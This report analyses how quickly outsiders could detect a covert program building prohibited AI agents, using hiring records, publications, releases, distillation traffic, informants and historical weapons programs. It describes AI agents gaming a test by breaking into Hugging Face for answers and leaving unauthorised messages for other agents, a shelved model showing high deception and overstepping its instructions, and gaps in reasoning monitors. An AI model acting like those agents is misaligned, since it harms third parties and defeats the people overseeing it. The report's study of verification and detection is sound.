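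Profile edits are sometimes an early sign that a person will change employers. Bloom and colleagues found that about a fifth of American users had rewritten the title or description of a job they had already left. Such edits become more common starting six months before a move. The rate among people about to move reaches 2.4 percent, compared with 1.1 percent a year earlier and about half that among people who do not move.

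The edits are a poor way to identify individuals who are about to leave. Among 5,000 AI staff, if the figures are monthly rates and 1 percent of the staff are about to change employers, the edits would flag one of the 50 people about to leave and about 25 of the 4,950 who are staying. Most of the real departures would also be unrelated to a covert program.

People's habit of rewriting their profiles can also mislead an investigator who tries to work out years later who did what. Bloom and colleagues estimate that researchers who judge past jobs by today's profiles overstate the presence of AI skills before ChatGPT by about 30 percent. Dated copies of the profiles solve this problem, but only if someone saved them at the time.

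### The number of key researchers

An agency could avoid much of the delay by watching named people instead of whole workforces, if there are few enough of them. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the draft agreement on superintelligence discussed earlier, has published rough counts of such people.

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
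| People critical to frontier AI development | probably hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions to tens of millions |

In a post defending the agreement, a member of the team guesses that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its present rate if the top 500 researchers stopped frontier work, but calls this an uncertain gut estimate. A government could easily check on 500 people. If an official confirmed each researcher's workplace every week, the official would notice a departure after three or four days on average, instead of waiting months for a dataset.

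A list of 500 names covers the people needed to push the frontier forward, but repeating published work, such as the DeepSWE and INTELLECT-3 recipes, takes far less talent. The list may therefore work well for finding a covert project that aims at superintelligence but poorly for finding one that copies last year's agent. The people who could work on the second kind of project are probably closer to the 70,000 conference attendees, and every month many of them change jobs for ordinary reasons.

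Limiting access to chips would not make up for this. MIRI cites early research which found that about two thirds of recent algorithmic innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. According to the same research, many innovations still need a larger test before anyone can rely on them.

For declared laboratories, MIRI suggests placing auditors inside the organisation. The United States already requires two resident government inspectors at every nuclear power plant. An auditor who attends meetings and talks to staff could notice within weeks that a team had stopped working on its official project, a change that outside hiring records would not show. How well this works depends on how much access the auditors get, and MIRI says its plans for verifying research restrictions are still in development.

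### When AI systems do the research

All of these counts rely on people doing the research. MIRI's author expects verification to become harder once AI systems drive progress, and gives this as a main reason to reach an agreement soon. Leading laboratories already hand a growing share of their research to agents.

A smaller team gives analysts fewer chances to notice something. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of leaving a trace that analysts recognise, the chance that at least one does is

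1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 5 percent, an invented figure, analysts have a 92 percent chance of noticing a team of 50, 40 percent for a team of 10, and 14 percent for a team of 3. The same arithmetic applies to any trace that comes from individuals, including reports by staff.

Automation also makes it harder to decide whom to watch. If an agent can supply expertise that only a few hundred people have today, a covert team no longer has to recruit any of them. Even a short, accurate list of leading researchers would then be of little use, because none of them would need to change jobs.

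Two things limit this effect. Research agents run on chips, so a developer that replaces people with agents needs more computing power, which may leave traces of its own. And under a tools-only rule, a research agent is itself a violation, so the developer has to build the first one with human staff or use one that was in circulation before the rule took effect.

### How long publications take

Researchers publish through several channels, each with its own delay. A preprint is a paper put online without waiting for peer review, usually within days of submission. Most of the delay comes earlier, while the authors finish the experiments and write the paper.

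Publishing a peer-reviewed paper takes months longer than posting a preprint. The Chinese company DeepSeek posted its preprint on the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published the reviewed version that September. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing. In the United States, applicants who don't seek protection abroad can ask the office not to publish the application before it grants the patent.

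Companies often publish a report on a new model when they release it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and published its report in March 2023, about seven months later. Laboratories now release models much more often, so the delay may be shorter today.

| Channel | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 0–14 months after training ends | calculated for the Chang Guang model, described below |
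| Peer-reviewed paper | about 8 months after the preprint | measured for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patent application | 18 months after first filing | legal rule |
| Model report | about 7 months after training ends | measured for GPT-4 |

Three of the four figures come from single cases, and all of the work was done openly, so the figures show how soon researchers publish when they are willing to. A covert developer would have no reason to publish its prohibited work, so the papers useful for detection are likely to be ones its researchers consider harmless. A team might describe a method or a new set of practice tasks without mentioning the system it built them for.

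Patent applications appear too late to give timely warning of almost any program. If a developer already had a base model and filed on its first day, the application would still appear a year or more after the agent was ready. If the program started from an empty site and took the full 36 months, and the government needed three months to respond, timely warning would require the developer to file within the first 15 months and analysts to confirm immediately what the application meant.

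### The Chang Guang satellite model

In December 2026 reporters reported on *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a research paper that had been public for more than a year. It was written by employees of Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese company that operates the Jilin-1 group of Earth observation satellites. *CGEarthEye* described five models that analyse satellite images, the largest with 1.1 billion parameters. It listed 16 Nvidia A800 chips in a table of equipment and gave the length of the work as 150 days.

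Nvidia designed the A800, a version of the A100, to comply with the American export rules of October 2022. The chip went into production in the third quarter of that year, according to TechNode's *GPU giant Nvidia offers A800 for Chinese clients* (2022). Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reported that Chinese computer sellers were advertising products with the chip by early November.

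Nvidia could export the A800 without a licence for about a year. In a filing of 17 October 2023, Nvidia (2023) listed it among the chips that would need a licence under new rules. On 23 October, the government told the company that the requirement applied immediately instead of from mid-November, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

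The paper doesn't give the training dates, but Yi and colleagues used images from all four quarters of 2023, so they could not have had the complete set before January 2024. The paper appeared in July 2025. If the team trained on the complete set throughout, the 150 days of training began between January 2024 and early March 2025 and ended between late May 2024 and July 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
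| November 2022 | Chinese sellers advertise products with the A800 |
| 23 October 2023 | Exports of the chip to China require a licence |
| January 2024 to March 2025 | Training begins |
| July 2025 | The paper appears |
| April 2026 | The *Financial Times* links a Chang Guang satellite to Iranian surveillance of American bases |
| 8 May 2026 | The United States imposes sanctions on Chang Guang |
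| 3 December 2026 | CNBC reports on the chips |

The trace delay, from the start of training to the paper, was therefore 5 to 19 months. CNBC's report came another 16 or 17 months later, for a total of 21 to 35 months. Intelligence agencies may have read the paper much earlier. But the public report came nearly seven months after the sanctions, even though the sanctions gave people a reason to look up what Chang Guang had published.

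The news accounts differ in how far they go beyond the paper. International Business Times' *Nvidia Chips Were Used To Train The AI Of a Chinese Satellite* (2026) states that the chips improved the ability of an Iranian-owned satellite's AI to identify military targets, citing documents from the private intelligence firm Tesari that CNBC reviewed. Stephen N R's *American chips, Iranian strikes* (2026) is more careful, reporting that CNBC could not establish whether anyone had used the model on the images connected with the Iranian attacks. The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) also notes that the available records do not show that Iran used the model.

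It is also unknown when Chang Guang acquired the chips. Chang Guang could have bought all 16 during the year when exports needed no licence, in which case the sale was probably lawful. Nvidia says it followed the export rules when supplying Chinese customers, and there is no evidence that it knowingly supplied Iran. China denies the earlier *Financial Times* report about the satellite. The paper shows only that a Chinese satellite company trained image models on 16 A800s.

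Even so, Yi and colleagues disclosed work that most of the other signals would have missed. They named the user and the chip, and gave the number of chips and the length of the work. Sixteen A800s are equivalent to about five H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, too few to require registration under the draft agreement and far too few for satellites to find. At full rated speed for 150 days, they would have performed 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than the agreement's limit for post-training. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on the day of the CNBC report that the company has no system for knowing the end users of its chips.

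As with tenders, an automatic daily search of new papers could have cut the second part of the lag to about a day, but it could not have shortened the first part, because the authors decided when to publish.

The case is a poor model for a covert agent program, because the authors had little to hide, like the Chinese buyers who named restricted chips in public tenders. The models also do nothing but analyse images, so a tools-only rule would permit them. An agent developer with the same equipment would probably have published nothing.

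### Missing papers and the Soviet bomb project

A developer that stops publishing can also attract attention. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split on their own. The American journal *Physical Review* printed a short report that July, and Flyorov expected physicists abroad to respond.

Early in 1942 Flyorov, then an air force lieutenant in Voronezh, looked through foreign physics journals in the university library. He found no response to the discovery and almost nothing else on fission. The best-known researchers in the field had stopped publishing on it. Flyorov concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

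Flyorov was right. American physicists had begun voluntarily withholding fission papers in 1940, and President Roosevelt had approved an expanded bomb effort in October 1941. The first test followed in July 1945, 45 months after Roosevelt's decision. Flyorov wrote his letter in month 6, 39 months before the test. The silence had begun more than a year before the decision, so *s* would be negative in the formula for the warning margin.

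Flyorov still took about a year and a half to notice it, partly because the war had interrupted his research. He also could not confirm the inference in his letter. Soviet spies in London had reported on British bomb research in the autumn of 1941, and it is hard to say how much the letter added. The Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942. It used the warning to start its own program, since it had no way to stop the American one.

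The inference worked because fission was a small field in which a few well-known people had published constantly and then stopped at about the same time. Even then, the silence could have had an innocent explanation, since many physicists had moved to radar and other war work, but that could not easily explain why a whole subject had disappeared.

An AI company's silence about its best methods has many more innocent explanations, since its competitors also withhold research. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware and the amount of computation, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI.

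Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let 1 percent of companies hide an agent program, and let 90 percent of those stop publishing on some relevant subject. If only 2 percent of honest companies also go quiet, a silent company has a 31 percent chance of hiding a program:

0.01 × 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.31

If 60 percent of honest companies go quiet for commercial reasons, the chance falls to 1.5 percent, barely higher than for a company picked at random.

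A tools-only rule would weaken the signal further, because law-abiding researchers would stop publishing on how to build agents once building them was illegal. Those papers would disappear whether or not anyone was cheating. Analysts would have to look for groups that used to publish regularly on permitted subjects, such as narrow systems, and have stopped.

How soon could they notice such a gap? If a researcher publishes λ papers a year at random intervals, the probability of a gap of *t* years by chance is

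e^(−λt)

Someone who publishes four papers a year has about a 5 percent chance of publishing nothing in a given nine months. An agency that watched 500 such people and treated a nine-month gap as a warning sign would have about 25 false alarms in any nine-month period. To expect only one, it would have to wait for a gap of 19 months.

A gap in publishing is easier to judge for a group than for one person. Ten researchers who each publish four papers a year, with no papers in common, would publish 40 in total, and a 27-day gap would be as unusual for them as a nine-month gap for one person. Colleagues write many of their papers together, so the true figure lies between 27 days and nine months.

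Papers about earlier work also keep appearing after a team has moved to a secret project. If a team normally takes six months to write up its results, it may keep publishing for six months after the covert work begins, and only then does a gap in its publications become visible. A developer that starts with a base model could have its agent in use before the last of the old papers came out.

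## Released products and online traffic

Outsiders who miss the purchases, the building work and the staff changes may first learn of an agent when someone offers it to customers. By then its developer has finished the training. A developer's own staff also normally use a model before customers do, and the program duration T already ends with that first use. If the release comes a gap G later, the signal arises at s = T + G, and the warning margin is

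M = T − (T + G) − L − R = −(G + L + R)

T drops out, so the margin is negative however long the program took. Even if analysts recognise the agent on the day of its release (L = 0), they are too late by the gap plus the response time.

A covert program may also never release anything, for example if a company wants an agent only to speed up its own AI research or a state wants one for espionage.

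### From internal use to release

Developers rarely publish the date on which their staff began to use a model. Anthropic did so for Claude Mythos Preview, in the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) dated 7 April 2026. Staff across the company could use an early version from 24 February, 42 days before that date. The true gap between internal use and release is somewhat longer, because a few people had already used the model during a 24-hour check of whether it might damage Anthropic's internal systems. The April release also went only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work.

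OpenAI is less exact about GPT-6 Astra, saying in its launch material only that it rolled the model out internally "weeks before launch". *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, describes several days of tests on an upcoming model named Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that the model launched on 3 September, at first for a limited set of organisations. A version good enough to test therefore existed at least 27 days before the first customers had access.

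| Model | Earliest known date | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (training ended) | March 2023 | about 7 months |
| OpenAI o3 | 20 December 2024 (test results announced) | 16 April 2025 | at least 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (wide internal use began) | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 (tests under way) | 3 September 2026, to selected organisations | at least 27 days |

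The gap seems to have shrunk since GPT-4, but the starting dates mark different events, and four models are too few to establish a trend. Records of outside safety testing could give a minimum gap for more models, since testers get a model before its release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the published access times, but many developers that use outside testers never say how long the testers had.

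Competition probably keeps these gaps short, because a company that holds back a finished model loses customers to its rivals. A covert developer has no such reason to hurry. Even with Anthropic's 42-day gap, immediate recognition and the three-month response assumed earlier, the margin is −(1.4 + 0 + 3) = −4.4 months.

OpenAI's August post also shows how short the lag can be when a developer wants to inform people. The company concluded one evening that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and told the public the next day.

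### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had scrapped the release because researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

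Someone watching only for products would have seen no launch in October, which looks the same as an ordinary delay. The press reported on the model between 3 and 33 days before its planned release, presumably through people who knew of the tests. Neither news report gives the date when OpenAI's staff first used the model, so the full lag is unknown. A cancelled release also doesn't show whether the company still uses the model internally.

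Unlike OpenAI, which operated openly and had a launch date to cancel, a covert program would have had no launch date for a newspaper to ask about.

### Copying other companies' models

Some online traffic appears before the agent is finished. Distillation requires many requests to a stronger model, which must come before the training that uses the answers. So *s* is smaller than T, and the company that runs the stronger model can see the requests.

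In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning; grading answers for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use |
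| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use |

Together this is about 16.5 million exchanges, or roughly 690 per account, which is not much for a business customer. Use per account varied widely. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which means they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each if "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand. A single request of this kind may look harmless. Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear only when tens of thousands of similar requests arrive from many coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

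Anthropic gives neither a start date nor a detection date for any of the campaigns, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. It says it caught MiniMax's campaign while the requests were still coming in and before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic could then watch MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

The public learned of all three campaigns on 23 February 2026. Anthropic says it shares technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and "relevant authorities", but it does not say when it first told a government.

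Distillation traffic is unusual among the outside signals because the provider can read what the developer wants its model to learn. A large number of examples of a model using tools over many steps suggests that the developer is building an agent, although a company building a permitted coding tool might want some of the same examples.

The provider can also close the accounts on the day it notices the collection, without waiting for a government. Suppose a developer with a base model starts collecting answers on the first day and needs four months to finish its agent. If the provider notices after one month and a government then takes three months to act, the margin is 4 − 0 − 1 − 3 = 0. Closing the accounts after one month helps only if the developer is still collecting answers, and collection may not take long. At an assumed 100 requests per account per day, 24,000 accounts would collect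 16.5 million answers within a week. Closed accounts can also be replaced. Anthropic found one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those Anthropic banned.

This signal would probably weaken under a tools-only rule. Companies could no longer sell access to agents, so there would be fewer examples of agent behaviour to copy. A developer with a capable open-weight model could generate examples on its own chips without sending requests to anyone. It might not need examples from a stronger model, since DeepSWE's developers built it without them.

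### The break-in at Hugging Face

Once an agent is in use, its own activity can expose it. In the case with the clearest dates, from July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI (2026) soon explained that one of the models involved was an internal research prototype the company had never intended to release, so monitoring released products would not have found it.

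Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The dates of the intrusion come from Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion began |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves an unauthorised message for other agents | −58 |
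| Late May | An OpenAI team sees such messages and forbidden internet access | about −44 |
| 9 July | The intrusion begins | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off access and the activity stops | 4 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 7 |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation | 10 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | 11 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 12 |
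| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish full reports | 48 |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within about four days. By the seventh day it had established that an autonomous AI agent was responsible and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It still did not know which model the agent ran on or who owned it.

Hugging Face was quick partly because it used language models to sort its security alerts and then work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The agents were also easy to notice, since they took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days by the company's count, or roughly 160 an hour. An agent that worked inconspicuously through ordinary accounts would give its targets much less to notice.

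Finding the owner took OpenAI's cooperation and some luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI. Four days later, while investigating suspicious activity on its own network, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the intruder was its own agents. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that agrees that OpenAI did not know until after Hugging Face had gone public.

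The lag from the first action to a confirmed finding that identified the owner was 11 days. This is a favourable case, because the agents belonged to a known company that searched its own records and came forward. A covert developer would not have come forward, and Hugging Face's own investigation had not identified the owner. Four to seven days may be a fair estimate of the time a capable victim needs to recognise an attack by a covert agent, but the case gives no upper limit on the time needed to trace the agent to its owner.

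### Seven weeks of missed signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's lag is much longer if measured from the first sign of trouble inside the company. The alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the unauthorised message on 12 May. OpenAI owned the computers, held the logs and had a security team, which is more access than most inspectors could expect.

In late May, over seven weeks before the alert, one of OpenAI's own teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the security team repaired the system and tests resumed. The people in charge of the repair did not know how significant the messages were. In the terms used at the start, the trace and collection delays were short, and nearly all of the lag was recognition delay. A government that placed auditors in a declared laboratory could have the same problem, since the auditor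 who sees something odd may not be the one who could tell what it means.

OpenAI believes that automatic monitoring would have helped. It has programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag suspicious plans, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for this type of behaviour after learning what the agents had done.

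The company also says its staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That makes R half an hour, compared with the three months assumed here for a government, but only someone who already controls the computers can respond that fast.

Outside confirmation took longer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared 36 days after OpenAI's announcement. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. The investigators could count these agents because OpenAI let them into its offices. To investigate a covert developer, they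 would first have to find its building and get permission to enter.

The warning came too late to catch the training itself, whichever start date is used. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI started the training runs on 7 May and 11 June. OpenAI says that a model from that period drove most of the intrusion, but does not tie the model to a date. The agents therefore began attacking outside companies four to nine weeks after this last stage of training started, and nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known about the model before then.

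### What a late finding can still prevent

Detecting an agent quickly still matters after it is ready, because each day of delay allows another day of use. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion in four days without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI started to halt the tests on 19 July and later deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. If an investigation had needed the full 48 days to reach the same point, the agents would have kept running for more than a month longer.

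If customers use a released model over the internet, authorities can cut them all off at once by shutting down the developer's servers. Closing the company does not disable copies of the weights that customers have already downloaded. Finding a covert program after internal use has begun but before release can therefore still be valuable, since it may keep an existing agent from spreading. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the developer made the decision about release itself, after its own tests.

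Distillation is the only trace in this group whose discovery can affect the first training, and only while the developer is still collecting answers. The developer would keep its chips and base model, but losing access to those answers might force it to use a weaker model as its source or create more of its own practice tasks.

If the authorities stop an agent in use but miss a copy, the developer could have it working again elsewhere in a week to a month, based on the earlier estimate for a finished model.

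## Informants and leaks

An employee on a covert program can report it while the agent is still in training, and can tell analysts what the finished model is for, which chip orders, buildings and power readings rarely reveal. But no agency can predict whether or when an employee will talk, and a report without other evidence may not persuade anyone.

### From learning of a program to a confirmed report

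An informant's report goes through five steps. The informant learns what the program is for, decides to speak, and finds a safe channel to an official. The official then has to believe the report, and analysts have to corroborate it with independent evidence. In the formula for the warning margin, the first three steps end at s, when the report arrives, and the last two make up the detection lag L.

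The core team of a covert program knows its purpose from the first day, but a technician who installs the servers may never learn it. Even in a democracy, people who know the purpose can take years to decide to speak and find a way to do so. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, complained to his superiors in 1966 about the Tuskegee study, in which the service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld treatment. His complaints failed to stop the study, but he did not go to the press until 1972.

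Frederic Whitehurst of the FBI's forensic laboratory wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about unsound forensic methods between 1992 and 1997, but they ignored him (Grimes, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, 2016). An employee who reports a covert AI agent program to the managers running it can expect a similar response.

Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI makes the fourth step harder in two ways. Much valuable information about AI is technical and in unfamiliar jargon, so Mulligan doubts that officers who recruit informants would recognise it, and an officer who did not recognise it would not report it. Language models also help fabricators invent a plausible career, a steady supply of false reports and the documents to support them.

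Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98 percent, analysts would still have to corroborate every story that passed. Suppose that 1,000 people offer stories about secret AI projects and only 20 are honest (both figures are invented). If the system has the same error rate for both groups, it passes about 20 honest informants and about 20 fabricators.

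### What an informant can show

Someone on the team knows whether the developer is building a permitted coding tool or an agent, and may be able to hand over the training tasks, the test results or the instructions the model receives.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews with staff to be effective, partly because these methods can check many kinds of claim, including those about models and development practices. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs among six largely independent layers of verification, and note that governments could start them without new technology. But they call the programs' effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are. Interviews have a similar weakness, since they depend on how well the accomplices can lie.

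An informant may also know only part of the program. An engineer who writes practice tasks might believe they are for a permitted product. Inspectors with a copy of the tasks could judge that for themselves, but from the engineer's opinion alone they would learn little more than which site to visit.

### Tips about company fraud

The largest collection of figures on insider tips is about company fraud. Every two years the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects cases that its members have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Professional Security's *fraud red flags and losses* (2026).

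| Figure | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds exposed by tips | 43% | share of discovered frauds, 2026 |
| Duration of a fraud | median 12 months | start of the fraud to detection by any method, 2026 |
| Duration with and without a hotline | 12 and 18 months | the same, in the 2022 edition |
| Whistleblower lawsuits in the United States | median 38 months | filing to the end of the case, where the government joined it |

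The frauds varied widely in length around the 12-month median. A third lasted less than six months, and 5 percent lasted more than five years, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*.

The 12 months run from the start of the fraud to its detection, so they include both s and L. If half of all covert programs surfaced within 12 months and the government needed three months to respond, the median margin would be 0 to 21 months for a developer with an empty site (15 − 12 − 3 to 36 − 12 − 3) and −14 to −9 months for a developer with a base model.

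These margins are probably too favourable. The employer in a fraud case is normally the victim and wants to hear from its staff, but in a covert program the employer is the offender. Someone who can describe a prohibited agent in detail has also probably helped to build it, unlike a bookkeeper who notices a colleague stealing. The ACFE has no data on frauds that nobody discovered, so its median is biased downward, like other recorded lags. But a covert program may involve more people than a typical embezzlement, and Mulligan finds that many potential informants in AI are conflicted about their work.

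The hotline figures, from ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022*, suggest that an easy way to report fraud brings it to light about six months sooner. Some of that difference may arise because companies that set up hotlines are also better at catching fraud in other ways.

The last row of the table covers the time after someone makes a report. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows of fraud against the US government can file a sealed lawsuit on its behalf. The government has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to join, but courts often extend this. In a 2006 review, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the cases the government joined took a median of 38 months from filing to conclusion. As with chip smuggling, much of that time goes into building a legal case or negotiating a settlement, and officials may believe the informant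 long before the case ends. An agency that only had to stop a program could presumably act much sooner.

### How the number of people affects secrecy

Grimes set out to estimate how long a conspiracy of a given size can last. He assumed that each participant has a small, constant chance of exposing the secret, by accident or on purpose. If N people know the secret, the chance of exposure within t years is

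P = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is the chance that one person exposes the secret in a year, and φ is the resulting rate for the whole group.

Grimes estimated the chance that any one person exposes a secret in a given year, using three secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study and the FBI forensic scandal. He assumed each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was. PRISM lasted six years, and he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about it, which gives the lowest rate, about 4 in a million per person per year. The FBI case also lasted six years but involved at most 500 people, which gives the highest rate, about 245 in a million.

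| People who know | Leak rate | Exposed within 6 months | Within 1 year | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | lowest | 0.004% | 0.008% | 0.02% |
| 20 | highest | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | lowest | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| 2,000 | highest | 18% | 32% | 69% |

Even at the highest rate, a team of 20 would have a 50% chance of keeping its secret for about 140 years, while a group of 2,000 would have the same chance of keeping it for less than two years.

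The formula understates the risk of a leak for large groups. Since φ is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so the formula gives a secret known to a million people a 37 percent chance of surviving its first year. If people leaked independently of one another, the chance of a leak within a year for 2,000 people at the highest rate would be 39 percent instead of 32. For 20 people the difference is negligible. A separate error affected the results for groups that change in size. A reader pointed it out three days after publication (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*), and Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed it without changing the results for groups of constant size.

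The leak rate, p, is a bigger problem than the formula. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes estimated it from three very different cases, all of them exposed, when nobody knows how many secrets have survived. That would make p too high. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions instead of the people in a position to find out, which makes p too low. If only 300 (an invented figure) of the 30,000 staff had known enough to expose PRISM, Grimes's lowest estimate of p would be a hundred times higher. Grimes acknowledges both problems. He chose large headcounts to be generous to the conspirators, and thinks the true rate is usually higher than his lowest estimate.

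Hagen also adopts a criticism from the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had been a conspirator. They were insiders who discovered what others were doing. For a covert agent program, N should therefore include both the team and everyone else close enough to notice something. At a declared laboratory, this could be hundreds of colleagues who share offices, computers and meetings with the team. An isolated secret site has fewer such people.

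Grimes also assumes that a single leak would end a conspiracy. Hagen gives examples of confessions that the authorities and the press did not accept, and Whitehurst's letters are another example. Grimes estimates the time until someone talks, but leaves out the time until anyone believes them.

A covert program also doesn't have to stay secret for long. Hagen, crediting the philosopher David Coady, notes that many conspiracies succeed with temporary secrecy. A developer with a base model needs at most about six months of it. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, adds that arguments from leaks cannot rule out small groups that never need new members. A team that repeats a published training recipe on a few dozen chips is such a group.

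### Natanz and Vladimir Pasechnik

Two weapons programs show how long the steps took when the secret belonged to a state.

| | Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | Soviet biological weapons program |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the work | 1985 (centrifuge research); about 2000–2001 (construction) | 1973–1974 (creation of Biopreparat) |
| First suspicion | reportedly before August 2002, among American intelligence agencies | 1979, after an anthrax outbreak |
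| Disclosure | 14 August 2002 | October 1989 |
| Confirmation | February 2003, when IAEA inspectors visited | May 1990, when Britain and the United States confronted Moscow |
| Disclosure to confirmation | 6 months | 7 months |

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington about a secret nuclear site at Natanz. It said it had sources inside Iran, though some analysts suspect a foreign intelligence agency gave it the information. The group described the site as a plant for producing nuclear fuel but did not identify it as an enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, did so in December with the help of satellite images.

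The IAEA asked to see the site in September 2002 and expected to go in October, but Iran put the visit off until February 2003. IAEA inspectors then saw centrifuges in a pilot plant and a much larger plant under construction. This confirmation came one to three years after construction began, which was early enough to matter. Iran did not announce that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade until April 2006, partly because it had suspended the work.

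Pasechnik disclosed both the location and the purpose of secret Soviet weapons work. He directed an institute in Leningrad that belonged to Biopreparat, which ostensibly made civilian medicines and vaccines. In 1972 the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons. Western governments became suspicious when people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. In October 1989 Pasechnik defected to Britain while on a business trip to France, and told his interviewers that Biopreparat was developing biological weapons.

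He had worked in the program for well over a decade, so nearly all of the delay came before he spoke. Part of the delay was due to the lack of a safe way to report the program, since few people in his position could travel to the West. The British and American governments confronted the Soviet leadership seven months after he defected. Western experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts were evasive, and Russia did not admit to the program until 1992.

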